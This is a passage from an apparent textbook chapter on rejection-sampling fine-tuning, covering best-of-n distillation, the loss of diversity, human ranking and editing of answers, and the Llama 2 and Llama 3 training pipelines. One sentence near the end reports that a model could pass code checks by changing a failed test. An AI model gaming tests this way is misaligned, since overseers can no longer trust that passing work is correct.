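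The bound of log n − (n − 1)/n covers only the selection step, so a policy that overfits during training can move much further from the original model. If the policy memorises its one winner y for a prompt, its KL divergence from the original model π on that prompt is −log π(y). For a winner of 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each, that is 69 nats, compared with 2.43 for best-of-30. Short training runs and many different prompts reduce this risk.

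Sessa and colleagues built BOND (best-of-n distillation) to approximate πₙ by minimising a weighted sum of the forward and backward KL. The forward part is ordinary fine-tuning on winners. For the backward part, the policy generates an answer, and the algorithm estimates its rank F by comparing its score with those of other samples from the starting policy. It then raises or lowers the answer's probability based on that rank. On news summaries with n = 8, an equal mix kept both divergences low and reached ranks as high as the backward KL alone did, while the forward KL alone reached lower ranks.

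J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, needs only three samples per prompt: one from the policy and two from a slowly updated copy of it called the anchor. The policy trains on the better of the two anchor samples, and its own sample gets a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both. This value was chosen to make the average penalty correct for a median answer. Such an answer scores below both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which equals −log F at the median. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at any of four KL penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND for the Gemma 1.1 models in 2024.

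BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, keeps the fixed dataset and adds the worst of the n candidates. They prove that under πₙ, the log-probability gap between the best and worst candidates is wider than under the starting policy by an average of

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8 this is 18.1 nats. One part of the BoNBoN loss pushes the gap towards that number, so the developer doesn't have to tune a target. Used alone, this part lets the model lower the probability of both the best and worst answers, as long as the worst answer's falls further. In the BoNBoN paper's tests, the freed probability tended to go to very long responses. The other part of the loss is the usual supervised loss on the best answer, which prevents this.

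BoNBoN models won about 85% of comparisons with the starting model, close to the 8/9 (89%) that exact best-of-8 would achieve. DPO at a similar win rate nearly doubled the average response length. However, the same off-the-shelf reward model was used to choose the training data and judge the results, so the experiment shows that the policy learned to imitate best-of-n but doesn't show that people preferred its answers. In the film-review test, Amini and colleagues compared BoNBoN with their own method, which minimises the backward KL with PPO. BoNBoN produced only 4% to 7% of the best trade-offs between KL divergence and win rate or reward, while their method produced 50%.

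The evidence against plain fine-tuning on the best samples is therefore fairly consistent, but it comes mostly from small models, one or two rounds of data and few candidates. BOND and the method of Amini and colleagues also need fresh samples throughout training, so they lose much of the simplicity that makes rejection-sampling fine-tuning attractive.

Plain fine-tuning helped in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested whether models got better at mathematics problems when allowed several attempts. Training Gemma 2B on the best of 16 solutions raised its best-of-n accuracy, but training it on all 16 did too, so selection can't explain the whole gain. Reinforcement learning that directly optimized best-of-n accuracy raised it more than either method.

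### What repeated rounds add up to

A second round samples from a policy whose scores follow Fⁿ, so its winners follow (Fⁿ)ⁿ, or F to the power n². After m rounds the exponent is nᵐ, so m rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵐ from the original policy. Sessa and colleagues use this identity to justify working with n = 2. Six rounds at n = 10 are equivalent to best-of-1,000,000 but use 60 samples per prompt.

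If scores start out normally distributed, the average score after each of the six rounds is 1.5, 2.5, 3.2, 3.9, 4.4 and 4.9 standard deviations above the original mean. The first round adds three times as much as the last. The KL divergence rises by about 2.3 nats in every round after the first and reaches 12.8, so later rounds increase the reward less per nat.

The identity assumes that the policy imitates best-of-n perfectly in every round, that each round samples from the latest policy, and that the reward model never changes. Perfect imitation is the least realistic of these. If an excellent kind of answer has a probability of one in a million on every prompt, a million samples for one prompt would include it 63% of the time. But ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts are also a million samples, so the first round's training set would contain about one such answer. For the identity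 to hold, the policy would have to learn from that one example to make such answers ten times as probable on every prompt. More likely, it learns nothing from the example, and the answer stays as rare or disappears. Repeated rounds are good at amplifying answers that are already fairly common, but much worse than a true best of a million at finding rare ones.

The identity holds up better when the training objective imitates best-of-n more closely. Sessa and colleagues ran BOND repeatedly on news summaries with n = 2 and n = 4, moving to the improved policy every 1,000 training steps, and compared it with single runs at n = 4, 8 and 16. The single runs levelled off, starting with the smallest n, while the repeated runs kept improving. At the same KL divergence, the single and repeated runs reached about the same ranks, as expected from the identity.

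Developers often deliberately break the fixed-reward assumption by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds. Six rounds are then no longer equivalent to picking the best of a million samples under any single score. This is probably better, because the top-scoring sample out of a million is more likely to be one that a fixed reward model scored too high by mistake. Human preferences may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which people's tastes drift towards what the latest model produces. In such a loop, rising approval could mean that the model has improved, that people have got used to it, or both.

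### Loss of diversity

Every round makes the candidates more alike, which leaves the next round less to select from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which someone picks one of K samples according to the Bradley-Terry model, extended to K options, and the next model trains only on the picks. They prove that each round raises the average of eʳ by at least

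(K − 1)/K × (variance of eʳ) / (highest possible eʳ)

so the more the rewards vary, the larger the guaranteed gain. Since the average can't rise past the maximum, the variance has to shrink towards zero. In the end only answers with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions as in the original model.

Under this theory, how much variety survives should depend on the kind of score. A verifier gives every correct solution the same score, so all of them should survive, with their relative proportions unchanged. A reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so one answer per prompt would eventually replace the rest, even if people judged several equally good.

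Experimental results for verifiers are less favorable. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds on its own solutions to competition mathematics problems, sampling 32 candidates per problem and keeping those with the correct final answer. First-attempt accuracy rose, but by less each round. The share of distinct equations among the correct solutions fell steeply, even though the filter did not favor any correct solution over another. The model got better at finding several different correct solutions in a batch, then got worse. Its chance of finding at least one correct solution ended close to that of a model fine-tuned only on the original human-written solutions.

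Adding a reward model that scored each step of the reasoning largely prevented the fall in diversity. Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering on the answer alone tends to keep similar lines of reasoning, while scoring the steps rewards different kinds of good reasoning. The theory predicts the opposite effect from finer scores, so this result suggests that imperfect imitation caused much of the loss.

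Models also lose variety when they are trained on their own output without any selection. Every finite sample misses some rare answers, so the next training set lacks them. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) tracked diversity over 50 generations of self-training and found that it kept falling, faster when each generation added more generated data. *No Model Required* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used more repetitive phrasing and fewer distinct word sequences after six generations of training on its own unfiltered text. The reward model is therefore not necessarily the cause when diversity falls over several rounds, and the random-selection control can show how much diversity falls without it.

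Some of the lost variety comes from wrong answers, and losing that part does no harm. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated it from the loss of variety among correct answers in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. On short programming problems, only 38% of the fall in diversity remained when they compared correct answers with each other, so most of it came from removing errors. On a test of following instructions with precise constraints, 83% remained. In story writing, diversity fell by 63%, even though an LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Win rates compare answers one pair at a time, so they don't measure how similar a model's stories are to each other.

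The breadth of the training data had a large effect on diversity. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity on average. A second version, fine-tuned further on data from a wider range of sources, regained some of that diversity and ended the stage 38% below the base model. Neither dataset consisted of the model's own top-scoring answers, but if two teachers are too narrow a source, a single model's top-scoring answers are likely to be even narrower.

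The obvious remedy is to mix in other data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if every round includes a fixed share of reference data, the policy stays within a bounded KL divergence of the reference and still earns more reward than it did at the start. In the 2023 experiments, however, fresh data slowed the decline without stopping it. The difference may arise because the proof assumes a model that can fit any distribution exactly. Developers can also mix in the best samples from earlier rounds, which helps the model keep skills it would otherwise lose in later rounds, such as the rhyming that one version of Llama 2 partly lost.

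Zeng and colleagues instead adjusted the selection before each round, trying several temperatures and score thresholds on a small set of problems and picking the combination that yielded many good solutions and few bad ones. With this change, the model kept improving after the usual methods had levelled off, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts also kept rising.

Counting distinct words is a poor way to monitor the loss of variety. In Olmo 3, variety of wording stayed level or rose during post-training while variety of meaning fell. By one measure, 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 answers that differed in meaning, and 16 from the finished models about 1.8. With so little variety, drawing more candidates mostly gives the reward model paraphrases to choose from.

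## What do human annotators rank and edit, and what does that add?

Human annotators judge answers that the policy has produced, and they edit answers to create new ones. The judgements are used to train the reward model or to choose the fine-tuning targets directly. Editing can add what none of the candidates contains. But an edited answer may not be a good training target, because the editor may use knowledge the model lacks or fix only some of the faults.

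### Choices, grades and ratings

The simplest judgement is a forced choice between two answers. Many developers also ask annotators to grade how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers often train the reward model only on which answer won, but they can still use the grades to filter out pairs that were nearly tied.

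Different groups of annotators may use the same grades differently. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons on a six-point scale with no option for a tie. The averaged grades clustered around "better" for one answer or the other on tasks handled by one vendor, but around a tie on multilingual tasks, which a second vendor handled. The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the answers more alike.

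Annotators can also rate each answer by itself. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. However, a comparison shows only that an annotator preferred one answer to the others, and Lambert points out that all of them may be wrong. A reward model can still learn from a comparison of two wrong answers, but fine-tuning a policy on the better one teaches it to imitate a wrong answer.

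OpenAI fine-tuned some of its early instruction-following models (text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models) on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that people had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. People did all the selecting, without a reward model, although many outside researchers had assumed that OpenAI trained these models with reinforcement learning. Selecting samples this way avoids reward-model errors, but someone has to read every candidate.

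### Ranking several answers

Showing more answers per prompt saves effort because the annotator reads the prompt only once. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four answers. They used 5,000 of these choices to train a model to continue stories in a positive tone, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

The table shows how many pairs each kind of judgement yields from four candidates.

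| Judgement | Possible outcomes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two of the four, with or without a grade | 2, without a grade | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 |
| Best two, in order | 12 | 5 |
| Best and worst | 12 | 5 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 6 |
| Best of four, plus an edited version of it | 4, plus new text | 7 |

A written comment yields no pairs, but it can explain a choice or guide an edit. When an annotator ranks only the top m of k answers in order, the partial ranking yields m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs, a count given in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019).

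A full ranking of four answers gives six pairs, twice as many as picking only the best answer, but the three extra pairs only compare the rejected answers with each other. These pairs help a reward model tell mediocre answers from bad ones. Best-of-n depends more on telling the top few candidates apart, so a developer might do better to use the same annotation time to have annotators pick the best answer for more prompts.

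To train a reward model on best-only choices, developers can use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. The probability that an annotator picks answer k out of n is

P(k is best) = exp(rₖ) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(rₙ))

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the answer the annotator picked. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose people see four of the Moon answers: the lamp and ball (2.0), the runner-up (1.0), a dull one (0.0) and the eclipse answer (−1.2). The formula predicts that they pick these 65%, 24%, 9% and 3% of the time.

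For a ranking, the model applies the formula first to all four answers, then to the remaining three, then to the last two. The probability of ranking the Moon answers in order of score is 0.65 × 0.68 × 0.77, or 34%. If the annotator ranks only the top two, the calculation stops after two factors and gives 44%, with no assumption about how the annotator would have ordered the other two.

Stopping early is valid if the other answers on the screen don't affect the odds of choosing one answer over another. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) describes this assumption, called Luce's choice axiom. Near-copies violate it, and a policy that has lost variety produces many of them. Suppose 73% of people prefer the lamp-and-ball answer to the runner-up, and the screen also shows a close paraphrase of the lamp-and-ball answer. The 73% will probably split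 between the two versions, giving each about 37%, while the runner-up keeps its 27%. A reward model trained on these choices would estimate that the lamp-and-ball answer beats the runner-up only 57% of the time. Removing near-duplicates before annotation avoids this error.

### Why pairs from one prompt are not independent

Developers often split a ranking into pairs and train on each with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains simulated robots from rankings, notes that this keeps the data but discards its joint structure. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs. Six independent choices could turn out in 64 ways, but the ranking has only 24 possible orders, because someone who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C.

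Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If four answers are equally good, an annotator asked for the best still has to pick one, and any given answer wins with probability 1/4. If its three pairs were independent coin flips, it would win all three with probability 1/8. Mistakes are also correlated across pairs, because an annotator who misreads the prompt can get them all wrong.

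Splitting some partial rankings into pairs also biases the scores. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, a 2016 paper on combining rankings, reports that giving every pair from a partial ranking equal weight can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and A to C 75% of the time, while B and C are equally good. If annotators mark only the best of the three, A wins 75% of the resulting comparisons between A and B, which matches the true rate. If they mark only the worst, the Plackett-Luce model implies that A wins 82% of them. Asking for the best, or for the top few in order, is therefore safer than asking for the worst if the developer plans to train on pairs.

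Dependence between pairs caused a problem when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each answer to a nine-answer prompt appeared in eight pairs, so the model could train on it eight times.

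Processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on new comparisons. It also meant that the reward model had to score each answer only once. Averaging gives a nine-answer ranking the same weight as a four-answer one, though it doesn't make the pairs independent.

### What an edit adds

If an annotator picks the better answer and then improves it, the developer has three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta used this format for Llama 3. It yields three preference pairs, and the edited answer can also serve as a fine-tuning target. For the Moon prompt, an editor could keep the lamp and ball and add that the child's head stands for the Earth, even if no candidate included that point.

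The three pairs differ in how informative they are. The annotator directly compared the chosen answer with the rejected one. Ranking the edited answer above the chosen one assumes that the edit improved it. Ranking the edited answer above the rejected one adds little, because it follows from the other two rankings. The edited and chosen answers may also be nearly identical, which can cause problems for DPO.

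### Comments and edits in HelpSteer3

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written comments and edits from more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Three to five people commented on each answer in 50 to 250 words, starting with a fixed phrase that rated its helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept the three comments whose ratings agreed most and gave them to a different person, who edited the answer. They left out answers that most annotators had called perfect, and answers that most had called unhelpful, since those needed rewriting from scratch. The final dataset has comments on 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461.

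Some editors ignored the comments and made the changes they preferred. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. When someone later redid the edit properly, Wang and colleagues kept both versions and used them as a preference pair.

Wang and colleagues trained one model to write comments and another to make edits. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. They suspect the loss function caused this, because it treats every token equally and human editors keep most of the original text, so copying gets most tokens right. They then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged copies and used it for reinforcement learning, and the copying stopped. A policy fine-tuned on edited answers doesn't see the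 draft, so it can't copy in the same way, but the loss still gives little weight to a correction of a few words in a long answer.

The comments seem to help on hard prompts. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions scored by an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct scored 85.0 by itself. With an editing model trained by supervised fine-tuning, it scored 86.4 when the editor had comments and 84.5 when the editor was trained without them. These differences are within the margins of error of about 1.5 points each way. On AlpacaEval 2, which has easier questions, editing without comments did better.

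Editing also improved on best-of-n selection. Picking the best of 16 answers scored 88.5 on Arena-Hard, while commenting on and editing eight answers and then picking the best scored 91.0 with similar computation. Fine-tuning the same Nemotron model on answers made this second way raised the score of its unedited answers from 85.0 to 88.4. This method is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a model as the editor. Wang and colleagues didn't also fine-tune on plain best-of-n winners, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the edits.

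### Marking faults for the model to fix

Annotators can also mark what is wrong and leave the rewriting to the model. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tick reasons from a list. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, with each rewrite building on the previous version. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so 277 answers yielded 1,303 rewriting steps, each of which produced one preference pair.

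This took little extra time, probably because careful reading takes most of the time either way. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose the better one.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained the same model on different pairs and had people compare the results. The table gives Elo scores, which come from a rating system developed for chess.

| Training data | Elo from human judgements |
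|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Fully rewritten answers, supervised fine-tuning only | 1377 |
| Ordinary pairs of sampled answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and full rewrite, as pairs | 1612 |
| Each step in the chain, as pairs | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between stepwise pairs and ordinary pairs corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The test used only 40 prompts and 263 human comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The models trained on rewrites also went through supervised fine-tuning first and used a different preference loss, so the data may not explain the whole gap. The extra 22 points from using every step were not statistically significant.

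The result most relevant to rejection-sampling fine-tuning is that supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers didn't help. With only 277 examples, that doesn't prove edited answers are poor targets. But the same rewrites were valuable when training paired them with the originals, so a developer who keeps only the edited answer may waste much of the annotator's contribution. Training on near-identical pairs needs care, because DPO sometimes made the model's output degenerate completely when CH-Wang and colleagues used it on the stepwise pairs. A related loss designed for similar pairs worked better.

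### Edits from ordinary users

People who use a writing or coding assistant edit its drafts anyway, so a deployed product can collect edits without paying annotators. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can use each edit in three ways:

- as a fine-tuning target, by training on the edited text
- as a preference pair, with the edited text chosen and the draft rejected
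- as a cost, by counting how much the user had to change

The best way to train on edits depends on how thoroughly people edit. If they fix everything, the edited text is a good target. If they fix only one annoyance, the result is better than the draft but may still be far from what they wanted. Fine-tuning on it also teaches the model the remaining faults, while a preference pair only teaches it that the edit is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues prove a bound for supervised fine-tuning that gets worse as users become less likely to edit all the way to the ideal answer. Their bound for DPO doesn't depend on that likelihood, but it requires the edits to cover a wide enough range of answers.

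In the experiment, Qwen3-32B simulated users by editing summaries and emails to suit preferences the assistant never saw, such as "question answering style". A thorough user applied every preference, while a partial user applied only some. The table shows how much a thorough user had to change after training, as a share of the answer's length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
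|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries, supervised fine-tuning helped a lot with thorough edits and hardly at all with partial ones, as the theory predicts. On emails, DPO was less sensitive to how thoroughly the user edited, but on summaries with thorough edits it did worse than no training. Combining the two losses worked far better than either alone on summaries, though not on emails with partial edits. Misra and colleagues also tried training all the models and having the system learn during use which one needed the fewest corrections. This was never the best choice, but it avoided the worst failures. Real users may behave less predictably than a model following a list of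 preferences. For example, they could leave a draft untouched because they were satisfied or just in a hurry.

### When a correct edit is a bad target

An accurate edit can still teach the model to make things up. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines edits to medical notes drafted by a commercial product across 30,000 patient encounters, and estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's input doesn't support. The clinician may have seen a new lab result or spoken to a colleague, but a model trained to produce the edited note from the original input learns to make up such details.

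Because those notes are private, Jeong and colleagues built a test set from public hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the clinicians' own summaries. After fine-tuning on the edited text, all three models' summaries shared more medical terms with the clinicians' but scored lower for accuracy. On a five-point scale measuring whether the patient's earlier notes support a summary, Gemma's score fell from 2.32 to 2.14, Llama's from 2.92 to 1.95 and Qwen's from 3.39 to 1.94.

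The remedy was to split each edit into separate changes and undo those that the input didn't support. Fine-tuning on the filtered text kept most of the gains in overlap and largely preserved accuracy. Nurse practitioners then reviewed summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases.

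The filter makes mistakes. It used GPT-5.5 to decide which changes the input supported, and its decisions matched clinicians' on 78% of a sample of edits to Gemma's drafts. It was much less reliable at separating general improvements from one clinician's personal style, matching experts on only 13 of 25 edits. Removing the edits it labelled as personal also lost some of the gains.

The same problem can occur outside medicine. A lawyer may add a fact from a phone call, or a programmer may fix code using knowledge of a private server. Before training on an edit, a developer can check whether someone with only the model's input could have made it. If not, the developer can undo the edit or add the missing information to the prompt.

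### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators often disagree, and how a developer should respond depends on why. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Disagreement is more likely when annotators pick the best of four, where chance agreement is 25%. On that task, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their hired annotators 38% of the time on tone and 46% on summaries.

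One view is that disagreement is noise around a right answer. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 73% of the time, a majority of three is right 82% of the time and a majority of five 87%. On this view, developers should collect several judgements, remove outliers and average the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* follows this approach, keeping the three judgements that agree most and dropping the comparison if even those are far apart. The remaining judgements have a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But this figure was calculated after filtering, so it doesn't show how often annotators agreed before it.

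The other view is that people want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several judgements per comparison. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where nobody felt strongly. In a sample of these disagreements, length was a factor in about 40%, and formatting and unclear prompts were also common factors. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. If 73% of people want a short answer and 27% want a long one, asking more people only makes the short answer more certain to win.

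Rejection-sampling fine-tuning makes this worse. A well-calibrated reward model would represent the 73–27 split as a score gap of 1, but keeping only the best candidate leaves only short answers in the training set. Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models gave similar score gaps to divisive and clear comparisons, even when trained on every annotator's judgement instead of the majority's.

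Predicting a range of scores for each answer worked better. One such model matched the accuracy of an ordinary reward model on the first dataset (66%). Given one divisive and one clear comparison, it identified the divisive one 62% of the time. The ordinary model did so 46% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. The improvement is modest, but it could help a developer find prompts where a single winner is misleading.

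There is also evidence that annotators share preferences. OpenAI trained InstructGPT reward models on data from four-fifths of its annotators. The models predicted the remaining annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the annotators whose data they were trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to the other annotators, although OpenAI had screened both groups with the same test.

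A third possibility is that some annotators have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people will choose when asked, even if they have no settled opinion or form one on the spot. Neither averaging such choices nor preserving them all recovers anything useful.

The data needed depends on why annotators disagree. If the cause is noise, each comparison needs more judgements. If annotators have different values, the dataset should keep each person's judgement, and sometimes it is also necessary to train on more than one good answer or specify in the prompt which kind of answer the user wants. If people have no real preference, it is best to leave the comparison out.

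Most datasets can't distinguish these cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a 2026 study of hate-speech labels, points out that with three annotators, a 2–1 split could reflect a real disagreement or one person misreading the post. Asking some annotators the same question again later would help. Someone who repeats a minority answer probably means it, while someone who keeps switching is probably making mistakes or has no firm view.

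## How did Llama 2 and Llama 3 use the method, and who uses it now?

Meta published the two most detailed accounts of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in large chat models, for Llama 2 in July 2023 and for Llama 3 in July 2024. Both pipelines are now outdated, but the reports describe failures and fixes that developers rarely publish. In several training recipes from 2025 and 2026, a reward model still selects fine-tuning data for chat, while verifiers and LLM judges select it for mathematics and code.

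### Llama 2

For Llama 2, Meta started with public instruction data, then found that several thousand careful examples from its own vendors worked better than millions from third parties. It stopped collecting written examples at 27,540. After that, annotators mostly compared answers, making 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 times the number of written examples.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches, which let it keep its reward models up to date. Each new version of the chat model gives different answers from the last, and Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. Before training a new version, they therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest versions. The two answers in each comparison came from different model variants at varying temperatures. When one variant was the previous version, Meta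 could also use the same judgements to check whether the new version was better.

Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, because an answer such as instructions for making a bomb might be helpful but unsafe. Meta trained a reward model for each, since a single model could have difficulty learning both standards. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. Meta started both reward models from chat-model checkpoints to give them the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge might favour made-up facts.

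Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5, sampling candidates from the latest version each time. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling. After that, it applied PPO to the rejection-sampled checkpoint before sampling again. During PPO, Meta used the safety score instead of the helpfulness score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. At that threshold, 89% of the answers flagged as unsafe were actually unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers were flagged.

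The best sampling temperature changed as training went on. For a version that had already been through this training, a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best when drawing 10 to 100 samples. This is higher than the 0.7 to 1 that other teams used, probably because training had made the model's answers more alike.

For Llama 2, only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidate responses. Meta trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring ones, so those models also learned from a stronger model. Touvron and colleagues left studying the effect of this to future work.

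### How version 3 got worse at rhyming

V3 was better than earlier versions overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on samples from V2. Each version also started again from the base model, so any skill the base model lacked had to come from the new training data. If V2's winning answers contained few good rhymes, V3 had few examples to learn rhyming from.

For later versions, Meta added the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds, including V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance. They noticed the loss by reading the model's output and give no figures for the loss or the recovery, so their account is stronger evidence that skills can disappear than that old samples reliably restore them. The average reward can rise even as the model loses a skill like this, because poems are only a small share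 of the prompts.

The size of Llama 2's overall improvement depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models rated its chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from V3 onwards. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version still won more than 60% of the time, but its lead was smaller. When people compared the 70B model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, it won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost the rest, so the two were nearly even. The prompts differed between tests, but the reward models probably overrated the model because they had been used to train it.

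### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes six rounds of a similar loop, with DPO in place of PPO. In each round, people compared new answers, and Meta retrained the reward model, used it to select fine-tuning data, and trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The largest model had 405 billion parameters.

For each prompt, annotators saw two answers, each from a different model. The models were trained differently, and some were stronger in a particular area such as code. Annotators rated their preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. They were then encouraged to improve it by editing the text or telling the model what to fix.

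The table shows what Meta did with each kind of data.

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons from all rounds | Training the reward model |
| Latest batches of human comparisons | DPO |
| Edited answers | Ranked above the chosen and rejected answers when training the reward model |
| Prompts collected during annotation | Sampling new candidates, typically 10 to 30 per prompt |
| Reward-model scores | Picking the best candidate as a fine-tuning target, and filtering data |
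| Synthetic examples for skills such as coding | Supervised fine-tuning |

Meta used only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better" for both the reward model and DPO. This removed the noisiest judgements, but also the kind of close comparison that best-of-n selection often involves.

The paper's list of fine-tuning sources includes the selected candidates, synthetic data and small amounts of human-curated data, but not edited answers. Some edits may have been part of the human-curated data, but their only documented use was to train the reward model. If that was their only use, they influenced the policy indirectly, by raising the scores of candidates that resembled them.

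The candidates usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round, or from the best one for a particular skill. In later rounds, Meta also gave the model instructions about tone, style or format during sampling, so the reward model could choose among candidates that were already closer to what Meta wanted. For code, these instructions produced more comments and clearer variable names. Better memory management, including storing each prompt once for all its candidates, more than doubled sampling speed.

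General English made up 82% of the human comparisons but only 53% of the fine-tuning examples, while code made up 7% of the comparisons and 15% of the examples. For code and mathematics, Meta could check answers by running programs or comparing final results, so it relied less on human preferences.

### Where selection needed help

Meta did not use rejection sampling to train tool use, such as calling a search engine, because it saw no gains on tests of that skill. Instead, annotators compared two of the model's messages at each step and chose one, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message.

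Training the Llama 3 405B model on its own programming solutions didn't help and sometimes made it worse, although the 8B and 70B models improved a lot when they learned from a larger model. Meta then added automatic checks. A parser and other tools looked for errors in each solution, and the model wrote tests and ran the code against them. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. A solution that passed could still be wrong, because the model could respond to a failed test by changing the test.

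For prompts in other languages, a high temperature sometimes made the model switch languages partway through an answer. Meta used a temperature of 0.6 in the final round. It also checked that each answer matched the language and script of the prompt before the reward model scored it.

The selected answers also needed cleaning because the reward model hadn't filtered out some unwanted patterns. In the early rounds, the data contained too many emojis and exclamation points, so Meta wrote rules to remove or change the affected examples. It also limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". Meta didn't report how much these patterns came from the reward model's preferences and how much from the policy's existing habits.

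Meta judged the quality of the fine-tuning data with two scores, one from a reward model and one from Llama 3 acting as a judge. An example passed the first test if its score was in the top quarter, and the second if it got full marks. For general English, Llama 3 graded accuracy, instruction following and tone.

The two scores often disagreed, and Meta kept every example that passed on either one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that combining them gave the best recall, meaning it found the largest share of the good examples in an internal test set. But keeping every example that passes on either score always finds at least as many good ones as using one score alone, and recall doesn't measure how many bad examples also got through.

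Meta first tried a stricter filter for code. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only the answers with both. Results on coding benchmarks got worse, mainly because the filter removed too many hard prompts, whose answers are more likely to contain mistakes. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed, which kept more of those prompts in the training set.

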